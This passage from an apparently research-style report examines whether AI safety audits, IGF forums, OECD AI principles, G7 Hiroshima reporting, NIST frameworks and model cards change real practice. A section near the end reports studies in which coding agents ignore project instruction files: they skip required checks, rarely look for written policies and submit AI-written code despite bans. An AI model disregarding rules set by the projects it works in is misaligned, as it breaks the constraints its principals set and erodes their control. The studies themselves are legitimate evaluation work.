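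The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models. The index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A company can supply facts about its own models that an outside team would never find, so part of any difference between OpenAI and Anthropic on this index, for example, may come from who wrote the report. The reports also cover particular models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so they reveal little about how the companies have handled later ones.

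The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies much more on expert judgement. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. They weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

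Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between editions, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 points below the cutoff for a C+. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven experts disagreed. By contrast, Wang and colleagues published a reason and a source for each of their 480 scores.

Some indicators also measure a company's relations with the institute or its agreement with a policy position. One records whether the company completed the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that statement without breaking any of its promises.

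### Where the rankings disagree

The audits can be compared most directly for the companies that appear in more than one of them.

| Company | White House audit, evidence to 2024 | Safety framework by the end of 2025 | Experts' overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes, before Seoul | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes, before Seoul | C+ |
| Google | 77% | Yes, before Seoul | C |
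| Meta | 67% | Yes, after Seoul | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes, after Seoul | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Did not sign | No | D- |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | F |

The White House audit and the experts' grades rank OpenAI and Anthropic in opposite orders, but this is weak evidence that the audits disagree. The two companies were one indicator apart in the White House audit, and its two scorers had initially disagreed on almost a quarter of all the answers. Both audits rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta.

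The contrast between 83% and a C is more informative. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a point whenever it had published evidence of a suitable step. The Future of Life Institute's experts judged whether the steps were good enough for the danger, and they could subtract credit for conduct that undercut them. For example, they considered Meta's written whistleblower policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising it. An audit that checked only for a policy would have passed Meta. The experts' approach should come closer to measuring actual practice, but it relies on their opinions about what is adequate.

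xAI and Zhipu change places depending on whether one counts documents or grades practice. xAI published a framework and Zhipu didn't, so xAI kept more of its Seoul promise. The experts agreed that xAI was slightly better on frameworks, but they ranked Zhipu higher overall. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking its risk thresholds to its decisions about releasing models. METR had credited xAI's framework with a condition for halting deployment. Both assessments could be right if the framework contains the condition but gives nobody a process for applying it, which is how symbolic compliance would look from outside. xAI also declined to answer the institute's survey for the first time, so the experts had less evidence in its favour.

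Auditors also differ in how they score promises that don't apply to a company. Wang and colleagues gave full marks for watermarking to companies that didn't produce images. The Brennan Center marked such pledges "not applicable", so Arm, for instance, neither gained nor lost from a pledge about policing content it doesn't host. The Brennan Center's rule is better for comparing companies, because giving full marks for irrelevant promises rewards a company for having a narrow business.

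All of these audits depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute consults news reports and whistleblowers' accounts, but it concedes that it can't verify most official statements and has to assume they are true. A reviewer with access to a company's internal records could go further. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* argues for such reviews and notes that Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission them. The reviewer could compare when a dangerous-capability test finished with when managers decided to release the model, and read what the managers knew about the result. If the decision regularly came first, the company's framework wouldn't be governing its releases, even if the company scored well on everything else.

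## Official monitoring of the Best Practice Forums and the OECD AI Principles

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and the OECD publish guidance and then report on what came of it, so they are assessing their own work, unlike the outside auditors of AI companies. Both can contact people whom outsiders can't easily reach. The OECD collects data from officials in 70 jurisdictions, and the IGF knows who ran each of its Best Practice Forums. But in their main reviews, neither asked the engineers whose work the guidance might have changed.

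### What the IGF counts

The IGF evaluated its two 2021 forums mostly by how active they were. It reported that the cybersecurity forum held four open online calls and had 458 mailing-list subscribers, while the gender and digital rights forum held eight calls and had 322. Both published a draft, ran a session at the annual meeting and issued a final report, so they met all six of the IGF's criteria. But a subscriber may never have opened the report, so these figures don't even establish awareness of it. The cybersecurity forum also sent its findings to a UN working group on digital security, but the evaluation doesn't cover what the group did with them.

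The IGF had been more candid a year earlier in *Reviewing past Best Practice Forums (BPF) to enhance future BPF work* (2020), which covers the 26 forums held from 2014 to 2019. The reviewers wrote that it was "difficult to assess and document real impact" and that they had only anecdotes to offer. They consulted the forums' facilitators, lead experts, main contributors and support staff, then invited comments on a draft. Both editors had helped run several forums.

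Such people know a lot about why a forum struggled. They reported, for instance, that forums often had six months or less to do their work, and that volunteers tended to come forward after the session at the annual meeting, just as the forum was ending. They are much less likely to know whether a network operator in another country read the report and changed anything. They may also hesitate to call their own forum a failure. An earlier version of the forums began in 2007 and slowly died out, which the reviewers thought might be partly because session organisers were reluctant to admit mistakes.

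In most of the successes in the review, one institution cited or listened to another. In 2017 the UN's special rapporteur on violence against women drew extensively on a forum's work on online abuse. An OECD working party quoted a forum that covered incident response teams. A forum on IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, got its findings onto the programme of a UN trade event. Outsiders can measure which networks use IPv6, so someone could have checked whether operators who took part in that forum adopted IPv6 sooner than similar operators who didn't.

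The reviewers considered counting citations and reused text. They decided against it because the IGF has to choose whether to renew a forum only a few months after its report appears, when few people could have used it. That is a sensible reason not to base renewals on citations, but it doesn't apply to the 2014 reports, which were more than five years old by then. The reviewers recommended a more attractive layout, a press release and a covering letter to relevant organisations to increase the forums' impact. Those steps would help if the reports weren't reaching the right people, but the IGF would still not know what readers did with them.

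### The Serbian incident response team

The strongest claim made for any of the forums is that one of them gave Serbia a national incident response team. The IGF has made at least three versions of this claim. It called the team's creation a "tangible outcome" in the summary of its *Best Practices Forum on Establishing and Supporting Computer Security Incident Response Teams* (2015). In the introduction to the same report, it said more cautiously that the forum's 2014 recommendations had served as input for building the team. By 2020 the reviewers claimed only that the people who set up the team had used the practices that the forums documented.

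If the forum created the team, Serbia would have had none without it. The version in which the forum supplied input is easier to believe, and it implies that Serbia might have had a team anyway, though perhaps a different one. Serbia was a candidate for EU membership, and the EU was then preparing a directive that would require every member state to have such a team, so the government had a strong reason to build one whatever the forum recommended.

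The input could still have mattered. The 2015 forum discussed how a team's position within government affects trust, because private companies often insist on sharing data only with a civilian agency that doesn't carry out surveillance. If officials had planned to put a team inside the security services but moved it to a civilian regulator after reading the forum's advice, that would be a substantial effect, even though the forum hadn't created the team. A researcher would need dated drafts of the plan or interviews with the officials to show this. The IGF's introduction instead cites a session at the IGF's own annual meeting, where participants confirmed that the work was useful.

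### The *Net Effects* study

The UK's technology ministry commissioned a much larger study of the whole IGF to inform the UN's decision on whether to renew the IGF's mandate. For this study, *Net Effects*, Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues (2024) interviewed 48 people and used software to analyse about 12 million words of IGF documents. They concluded that the IGF has had a lasting and significant effect on the internet's development.

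All 48 interviewees had extensive experience of the IGF, and 93% rated their support for renewing its mandate 4 or 5 out of 5. People who keep going to a forum presumably find it worthwhile, so this is weak evidence of what others think. Even in this group, only 70% gave a 4 or 5 when asked whether the IGF had produced relevant policy impact for their own region or sector.

The study's most prominent example is the growth of internet exchange points in Africa, and Caeiro and colleagues call the IGF a key driver of that growth. Exchange points connect local networks directly, so an email between two people in Nairobi needn't travel through Europe. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's counts.

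| Year | Exchange points in Africa | Average added per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 12 | |
| 2010 | 19 | 2.3 |
| 2020 | 46 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 53 | 2.3 |

The number more than quadrupled, but at a nearly constant pace. This suggests that IGF discussions did not set off a wave of construction, though they could still have had a steady influence. The series has no data from before the IGF first met in 2006 for comparison, so the counts are about equally compatible with a large effect and with none.

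Caeiro and colleagues describe a plausible route. An exchange point needs several competing operators to trust one another, and often needs a regulator to clarify or change the rules. National and regional IGF meetings brought operators and regulators together. But Caeiro and colleagues also mention money from Luxembourg's government and an EU–Africa fund, and it's hard to tell how much the funders relied on discussions at the IGF.

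A better test would use the fact that countries started their national IGFs in different years. If exchange points tended to open soon after a national IGF began, and rarely just before, the case would be stronger. It would still not be conclusive, because a country with an active community of network engineers might start both around the same time.

The best-documented case in the study comes from Brazil. In 2020 its telecoms regulator, Anatel, recognised community networks, which local people own and run, often where commercial providers see no profit. Anatel's announcement cited a manual from an IGF group. This is much better evidence than an interviewee's memory, although Anatel might have made the same decision without the manual. But the manual came from one of the IGF's self-organised Dynamic Coalitions, not a Best Practice Forum, and the exchange point claim concerns the IGF's meetings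 in general, so neither example helps much in judging the forums.

### The forums' merger in 2026

The IGF ended the forums as a separate format in 2026 without settling whether they had worked. On 3 June its secretariat told the advisory group, which plans the programme, that the secretariat could realistically support only four activities between annual meetings. It also proposed merging the forums with the Policy Networks, a similar format, and keeping a best-practice component, according to the IGF's (2026) notes. The IGF (2026) announced that the advisory group then reviewed more than 60 proposals, approved four Policy Networks, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure, and expressed broad support for the merger. *Words to Action*, by DotAsia, which runs the .asia domain, describes the forums as "rebranded and merged".

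The IGF cited limited capacity and a wish to streamline its work. The June notes and the announcement contain nothing about whether anyone had used the forums' reports. Participants at a meeting in Nairobi later that month did call for more practical impact and a stronger link between dialogue and implementation, according to the IGF's (2026) summary.

The UN had made the IGF permanent by the time of the Nairobi meeting, so the IGF no longer has to justify its existence every few years. That should make it easier to commission a less flattering study. The reports from 2014 to 2019 are now old enough that the reviewers' objection about timing no longer applies. The IGF could ask a sample of network operators whether they recognise any of the recommendations, and trace where the operators learned them.

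### From OECD principle to engineer

When the OECD Council adopted the AI Principles in 2019, it required the responsible committee to monitor their implementation and report on it within five years. The OECD published a first review in 2021, which covered the five recommendations to governments. According to the OECD, a second review in 2023 covered the initiatives that countries had reported by May of that year.

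The five-year report, OECD (2024), relies mainly on the same kind of data. Twice a year the OECD invites a contact person in each participating government to report new AI policies. By January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Of these, 850 came from the 46 countries that had adhered to the principles and from the EU. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017. The OECD concluded that adherents were implementing the principles.

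The number of initiatives the OECD matched to its AI principles doesn't by itself show that the principles influenced policy, because they are broad enough to cover almost any AI policy. The OECD matched more than 300 initiatives to the first principle, which concerns "beneficial outcomes for people and the planet", including Portugal's use of AI against illegal fishing. It lists a French law on government algorithms and the EU's data protection regulation under the transparency principle. Both date from 2016, so they can't be effects of principles that appeared in 2019.

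In the database, the 46 adherents and the EU reported about 18 initiatives each, while the other 23 jurisdictions reported about 7 each. Those 23 are a poor comparison group because most adherents are wealthy OECD members, which would probably have had more AI policies anyway and may also be more diligent about answering the OECD.

To affect an engineer's work through government, a principle has to pass through several steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

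1. **Principle to national strategy.** Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye all told the OECD that their strategies drew on the principles. The OECD also found that most strategies share the principles' themes, but this is weaker evidence, because governments helped to write the principles and may have put their existing plans into them.
2. **Strategy to legal definition.** The OECD reports that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI adopted its updated definition of an "AI system". Anyone can compare the texts, so this step has the firmest evidence.
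3. **Law to organisation.** Some governments now require particular work. Canadian federal bodies, for example, must publish an impact assessment before they launch a system that makes or supports administrative decisions. The OECD cites the requirement as an example of implementation, without counting how many bodies comply.
4. **Organisation to engineer.** The OECD's evidence stops here. It surveyed government contacts and sent a questionnaire to national delegates, and neither method could show whether an engineer had, say, kept better records of a training dataset.

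The OECD's wording helps determine whose work the AI Act covers, although the duties themselves come from the Act. For example, the Act can impose duties on a bank and the developer of its credit-scoring software only if the software falls within the definition. The EU's negotiations may also have influenced the OECD. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, and made one of the changes partly to align with other international processes.

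Governments reported that their main difficulty was turning the principles into "practical, actionable measures". One government wanted more work on whether the principles are effective, particularly against the risks of the most advanced systems. The answers came from a limited group, and the OECD's charts of opinions about generative AI draw on 17 respondents for its opportunities and 7 for its risks. The OECD also noted that few governments had mechanisms to monitor and evaluate their own AI strategies, so many may not know whether those strategies are working.

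Web traffic is the report's closest measure of practitioners' interest. The OECD's AI policy site had more than 50,000 monthly users in mid-2023, and its catalogue listed over 700 tools for making AI trustworthy. But those users could be students writing essays as well as engineers looking for a way to test a model for bias. A count of developers who had used a tool from the catalogue would be far more informative.

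Some governments had asked for due diligence guidance that companies could apply, and the OECD approved its OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI (2026) in January 2026. More specific advice should be easier to follow and to check, but this guidance is also voluntary, so somebody will have to find out whether companies use it.

### The Hiroshima reports

The OECD also collects reports directly from companies, which brings it closer to the engineers. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor whether organisations applied the code, as the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains. The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025. Organisations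 answer questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

Nineteen organisations had reported by April 2025, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a preparatory school. Seven were Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu and SoftBank, probably because Japan led the G7 when the process began. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

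The OECD analysed 20 of them in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and summarised the findings in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Many organisations said they have people attack their systems to find weaknesses. Developers of highly capable models said they had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the public usually can't read.

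The reports also revealed gaps. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but only some of the larger ones were testing watermarks or other technical ways of marking AI-generated content. Companies that only wanted to advertise themselves could have been vaguer about these gaps.

Several participants said that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication among their technical, legal and executive teams. This is the best hint in the official monitoring that a voluntary text changed what happened inside companies. It is also what one would expect if symbolic adoption can lead to real changes, since somebody has to find out the answers before writing them down. But participants reported these benefits to the OECD themselves, and a company can communicate better without making its models safer.

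Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance" of its answers. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate, and the OECD may remove one that acts inconsistently with its report. Since the OECD doesn't look for inconsistencies, it would probably need a journalist, an employee or a rival to point one out. The OECD also states that listing an organisation does not endorse it or certify that it complies with the code.

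The format also makes the reports hard to compare, according to Brookings, an American think tank that assessed the first round. It recommended stronger verification and a clearer idea of who the reports are for. The participants strongly objected to any ranking, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from reporting. They have a point as long as nobody verifies the answers, because a company that admits it has no watermark would rank below one that hints at a watermark it doesn't have. If someone checked the answers, a ranking could penalise the second company instead. Reputation can't do much to improve practice while the reports are neither checked nor compared.

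Even a truthful report wouldn't show that the code caused anything. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before the reporting began, so at least some of the thresholds they could report were already in place. Participants also told the OECD that they had other motives for reporting, such as preparing for regulation and reassuring clients. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that the organisations emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company that changed its risk assessments to satisfy the AI Act could describe the same changes in its Hiroshima report.

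In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the framework, with simpler questions and separate tracks for companies that build models, build applications or only use AI systems. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (OECD, 2026). The launch was in Paris during France's G7 presidency, and many of the organisations are French, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Governments seem good at recruiting participants from their own countries. However, a pledge is only an endorsement, and Mistral had already signed the Seoul commitments without publishing the safety framework they called for.

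The number of participants is also a poor measure of success, because the OECD has widened the framework to include smaller companies. Fifty reports could contain no more information about the most capable models than 25 did. Comparing each organisation's first and second reports would be more useful, and researchers could do this for at least 12 of the first 19 reporters, which are on the new list of pledges. They would have to allow for the new questions, because a company that had changed nothing might still give different answers. The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next analysis.

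### Influence on governments and vocabulary

A defender of the IGF and the OECD could object that changing what engineers do was never their main aim. The IGF wanted the forums' reports to inform policy debates in other institutions, and the OECD wrote its Recommendation partly to give governments a common language. A shared definition of AI is useful even if no engineer has heard of it, because it can spare a company that sells software in ten countries from dealing with ten different definitions.

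By this standard the OECD has done well, as the theory of focal points would predict, since a government loses little by adopting a shared definition and benefits when others use it too. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI partly through a list of techniques. The final version dropped the list and used wording close to the OECD's. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the draft shows what the EU might have written otherwise. The evidence on national strategies is weaker, because although some governments say they used the principles, governments were already hurrying to write AI strategies before the principles were adopted in 2019.

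The forums' record is more modest. Their work on online abuse did affect an official document, because the UN rapporteur used it, and the 2020 reviewers noticed that forums did best when an institution was already looking for input. This suggests that the IGF could have had more influence by choosing topics on which a decision was due soon. It could also have measured that influence with little effort by comparing a policy's final text with earlier drafts and with the forum's report.

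The defence doesn't cover everything the two bodies published. Half of the OECD's ten principles address the people and organisations that develop and use AI, and several of the forums gave practical advice on technical work such as setting up an exchange point. To report progress on those five principles, the OECD needs evidence about AI developers as well as governments. Researchers could start with Denmark and Ireland, which have put the principles into their public-sector guidelines. They could compare government AI systems built before and after the guidelines appeared, checking whether the staff responsible can trace the data behind a particular decision.

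## Surveys and interviews about security and AI frameworks

Surveys can reach the companies and engineers that the official monitors mostly left out, but the results depend heavily on how a survey defines "using" a document. For example, NIST doesn't certify companies that use its Cybersecurity Framework, so a company that rebuilt its whole security programme around the framework and one that borrowed a few headings can both call themselves adopters.

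### Counting users of the Cybersecurity Framework

US policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy and water, and gives each a lead federal agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has been asking these agencies about the framework for a decade. In December 2015, the first review in its *Critical Infrastructure Protection* series called for a way to tell whether promoting the framework worked. In 2018, GAO found that none of the nine lead agencies had measured how many organisations in their sectors used it. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three sectors, taken first steps towards doing so in four, and done nothing to measure it in the other nine.

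The agencies that did produce numbers counted different things. Suppose a power company has downloaded a security toolkit from the Department of Energy and assesses itself with the department's model rather than NIST's framework. Its contract with the Department of Defense contains the usual security clause. In practice, the company does 38% of what NIST's framework lists. The last column of the table shows how each method would classify it.

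| Sector | What the agency counted | Result | The example company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Contracts with a clause requiring NIST security rules that overlap with the framework | About 95% of contracts | Adopter |
| Energy | Organisations that downloaded the toolkit | 1,940 organisations | Possible adopter |
| Energy | Experts who reported using NIST's framework, alone or with the department's model | 71% of respondents | Not an adopter |
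| Energy | The same experts, plus those who used only the department's model | 94% of respondents | Adopter |
| Hospitals | Share of the framework that responding hospitals had adopted | 70.7% of the framework | 38% |

The third and fourth rows come from one poll, which the Department of Energy sent to 145 experts at 77 companies. Adoption of NIST's framework is 23 points higher if it includes people who used only the department's own model. One could reasonably include them because the department had matched its model to the framework, but the increase doesn't reflect any change in how they work.

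The defence figure is the highest in the table but one of the least informative. It shows what binding contracts required, so it can't show what the framework achieved as voluntary advice. It also doesn't show whether contractors met the requirement, and the Defense Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the department didn't consistently track this.

Organisations that agencies count as adopters may do only some of a framework's activities. The Environmental Protection Agency counted 146 of 264 eligible water utilities as adopters. In their first assessments, these utilities reported doing 38% of the framework's activities, according to status notes added to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020). After two follow-ups they reported 50%, a rise of 12 percentage points that GAO describes as a 32% increase in protections. All the utilities had asked for the assessments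 and received the agency's help, so the rise may not reflect what the framework does for utilities that only read it.

The choice of respondents matters as much as the wording. In a survey of small and medium-sized technology businesses, 63 of 100 said they used the framework, alone or with other guidance. Many also belonged to other sectors that the Department of Homeland Security oversees. Each of those sectors contains thousands of businesses, but none had more than 40 respondents. The Department of Agriculture sent questions to about 350 representatives of the food sector and got too few answers to use. In 2020 GAO interviewed 12 organisations that it had selected, and all 12 said they used the framework at least partly.

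Agencies have made some progress since then, but some of it is only procedural. GAO marked as "implemented" its request that the Department of Agriculture collect and report information on improvements, although the department had concluded in January 2025 that the extent of any improvement was unknown because food companies wouldn't share the information. The Treasury has argued that it can't compel banks to answer such questions. As of June 2026, the Department of Energy had not given GAO documents to support its latest claims about measuring the framework's effects.

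A better survey would mention the framework only at the end. It could first ask a random sample of companies whether they follow specific practices, such as keeping a list of every device on their network, and ask to see the list. It would then ask where the idea came from. This would separate companies that do the work from those that only know NIST's vocabulary, and would also identify companies that do the work without having heard of NIST.

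### What surveys show about the AI framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is newer, and there is less evidence on its use. One of the more useful recent surveys is by Stanford University and the consultancy McKinsey, which sells advice on AI. It began in December 2025 and had nearly 500 respondents in various regions, according to the bank MUFG (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 33% of respondents named NIST's AI framework as an influence on their responsible AI practices. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, was named by 36%, and the EU's data protection regulation by 60%.

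The 33% figure measures neither awareness of the framework nor use of it. Someone can know the framework well and not think it influenced anything, or name it as an influence after making only superficial use of it. The figure also can't show whether the framework's influence is growing, because the framework first appeared in the survey's results in 2025.

Companies may also have had legal reasons to pay attention. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that Colorado's original AI law, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised NIST's framework as a basis for a legal defence. The survey would not distinguish a company that adopted the framework to prepare for that law from one that adopted it because it was persuasive.

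The survey's results on stated practice are more encouraging, with the share of businesses that had no responsible AI policy falling from 24% to 11% in a year. But having a policy is only formal adoption. The survey also rated companies' maturity on a four-point scale, where level 2 means they are still integrating responsible AI practices and level 3 means all the necessary practices are in place. The average was 2.3, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. So even by their own account, most companies had not yet fully put their policies into practice.

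Respondents most often blamed gaps in knowledge (59%), followed by budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). Knowledge gaps may matter less than respondents said. In the experiment on biased algorithms, most of the engineers who received the technique they lacked didn't use it. Managers also find it easier to tell a surveyor that they don't know how to do something than that they decided it wasn't worth the money.

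Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, surveyed more organisations (1,000, across 20 industries) and asked about measures against particular risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Such questions reveal more about practice than asking about a framework by name. But the answers are self-reported and can't show whether any document prompted the measures.

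People may not know about a policy that covers them, even if senior staff report having one. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) describes interviews with teams at one software organisation, where 59 of the 65 people who answered the standard questions either didn't know of an AI policy or were unclear about its details. Frequent AI users did only slightly better, with 31 of 36 giving one of these answers, compared with 28 of 29 others. One organisation can't represent the industry, and the count combines people who had never heard of a policy with people who were vague about its contents. Still, the interviews suggest that a head of compliance and an engineer at the same company could honestly give opposite answers to a survey.

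None of these surveys provides evidence that NIST's AI framework changed anyone's work. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to compare what the same teams did before and after they adopted the framework, using records such as test results and postponed launches.

### What people who build AI say gets in the way

Interviews are better than surveys at showing why guidance stalls inside a company. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Many said their employers acted mainly in response to outside pressure, such as bad publicity or new regulation. Individuals often took on the work because they cared about it, even though their employers rewarded them for other things.

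Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem among people hired to do this work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, they interviewed 25 technology workers, most of them responsible for bringing ethics into product development. The interviewees struggled to get attention from teams whose priority was the next launch. Their companies used numerical targets, and ethics is hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on. Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised backgrounds.

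Ali and colleagues describe this as decoupling, in Meyer and Rowan's sense, but their interviews don't support the most cynical version of it, because the companies had hired people who sincerely tried to carry out the policy. Those people lacked the authority to delay a product, and better-written principles would not have given it to them.

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners to design a checklist for making AI systems fairer. Published principles are often too abstract to apply, and fairness work tended to depend on improvised processes and individual advocates. The practitioners thought a checklist could make the process official and give those advocates more influence.

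This is the interviews' best support for the idea that written commitments give dissenters something to use. But the practitioners were predicting what a checklist might do. The ARRIVE checklist changed very little, and an AI checklist might do no better unless somebody had the power to stop a launch over a missing item.

Most participants in all three studies already cared about the subject. They are well placed to describe the obstacles but may be too ready to blame their managers. An engineer who read the company's principles and thought them a waste of time would have been much less likely to take part, and might have given a different explanation.

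A newer study, *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026), tries to isolate the role of authority. A language model played four roles at a lender, from senior executive to system owner, the person in charge of one system. In each role, it had to apply NIST's AI framework to a problem such as an apparent racial or other disparity in lending. A language model then scored the 120 responses. All of them turned the framework into sensible activities for the role. But the scorer judged that those activities would improve how the organisation governed its AI in all 30 of the senior executive's responses and only 3 of the system owner's 30.

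These numbers are not evidence of how real staff would behave, and Simons and Broniatowski don't present them as a prediction. The result also follows partly from the scoring, which rewarded responses that reached someone with the power to act, and executives have that power by definition. Researchers could still test with real employees whether people who understand a framework can act on it only when they have a direct line to someone who can pause a system or pay for a fix.

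### Checking model cards

Researchers can check some claims about good practice by reading what developers publish. A model card is a short document that accompanies an AI model and describes things such as its training, test results and limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined the cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In October 2022, only 32,111 of its 74,970 model repositories (42.8%) had a card, but those models received 90.5% of the downloads.

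A minority of developers followed the practice, but most downloads came with a card. The better measure depends on the question. The same choice arises with networks and websites, because a few large organisations serve most users.

Many of the cards were incomplete. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. They may have written down what they already knew, such as how they trained the model. Finding a model's limitations takes extra testing, and reporting them might put people off using it. More popular models tended to have longer cards, perhaps because their developers had more staff or expected more scrutiny.

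A newer but much smaller count suggests that model cards now leave out different information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) assessed 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, the measures used to evaluate it and the computing power it needed. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why the model produces its outputs. Evaluation was among the most neglected sections in the earlier count, so its coverage seems to have improved greatly. However, the two studies used different categories, and a sample of 100 cards could easily include too many well-documented models.

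As with the audits of AI companies, a developer may have done the work but left a section blank, or filled it in after poor testing. Researchers could learn more by rerunning the tests reported on a random sample of cards and checking how often they get the same results.

Published documents and surveys can also show different trends. More businesses told Stanford and McKinsey that they had a responsible AI policy, but the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The comparison is loose because the index covers a handful of large AI developers and changed its indicators in 2025. Still, it is a reason not to treat the growth of policies as evidence of greater openness.

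### Coding agents and written guidance

AI systems called coding agents now write much of the world's software, so they now read some of the guidance written for programmers. Projects also leave instructions for agents in text files such as AGENTS.md, which more than 40,000 open-source projects use, according to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026). Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because researchers can log every file an agent opens and every command it runs, and so don't have to ask whether it read the guidance.

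Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked agents' work in 268 real projects against the projects' own instruction files. On average, agents followed an instruction 59.8% of the time, but they followed 54.4% of instructions in every relevant code change and 37.3% in none.

These rates are rough. For a quarter of the instructions, the researchers had only one relevant change to check, so the rate had to be 0% or 100%. They checked compliance with AI-written programs, and only 71% of the programs they inspected by hand tested the instruction correctly. Some instructions, such as an order to run a particular check before submitting code, leave no trace in the finished code. The researchers also had no comparison with agents that weren't given the instructions. An agent that copies the style of the surrounding code may comply with a style rule that it would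 have followed anyway.

Finding the guidance is a separate problem. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 tasks from 12 projects with 823 written policies between them. The agents broke 43.1% of the policies that applied, even though much of their code worked. They had been told where the policies were and asked to read them first, but they searched for them in only 28.9% of runs. Putting all the policies in one file removed the need to search, but raised compliance by only about 9 percentage points.

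In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) come closer to measuring the effect of a written rule. They gave four agents the same tasks with and without the project's rule on AI contributions quoted in the instruction file. Without the quotation, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. The table shows the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

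| Project's rule | No help | Rule quoted in the instruction file | After a message naming the broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the required checks | 4% to 92% | 8% to 92% | 90% to 100% |
| Disclose the use of AI | 17% to 40% | 20% to 77% | 55% to 97% |
| Don't submit AI-written work | 0% | 0% to 10% | 0% to 23% |

Quoting the rule greatly increased disclosure for three of the four agents but made almost no difference to whether they ran the checks. A message after the work was done increased both disclosure and checking much more. Each figure is based on about 25 to 30 runs, so differences of a few points mean little. Stronger agents were available by late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

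Bans on AI-written code were the hardest rules to enforce. They required the agent to refuse when a user had asked it to fix a problem. A project that wants to keep out AI-written code evidently can't rely on a sentence in a file to do it. Arguably, though, the user should decide whether to respect the ban, and an agent would have done enough by mentioning it and leaving the choice to the user.

Following the instructions may not produce better software either. An earlier test, *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026), found that agents followed instruction files well, but that the files didn't generally help them complete more tasks and raised costs by over 20%. The files were useful for specifying unusual coding practices, but the general project descriptions that AI companies recommend including did not help. A project could therefore limit its file to rules an agent couldn't guess, and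 turn as many of those as possible into automatic checks that send back work that fails them.

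## What predicts real adoption and what predicts compliance on paper

Engineers cite time, money and complexity as reasons guidance stalls. Researchers can use a statistical model to test whether organisations with more of these obstacles actually do worse. In the fullest such model, which concerns BCP 38, Lone and colleagues compared 250 internet providers in 61 countries, using measurements from April to September 2019, to find out why some left more of their networks open to forged traffic than others.

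### Which internet providers leave more gaps

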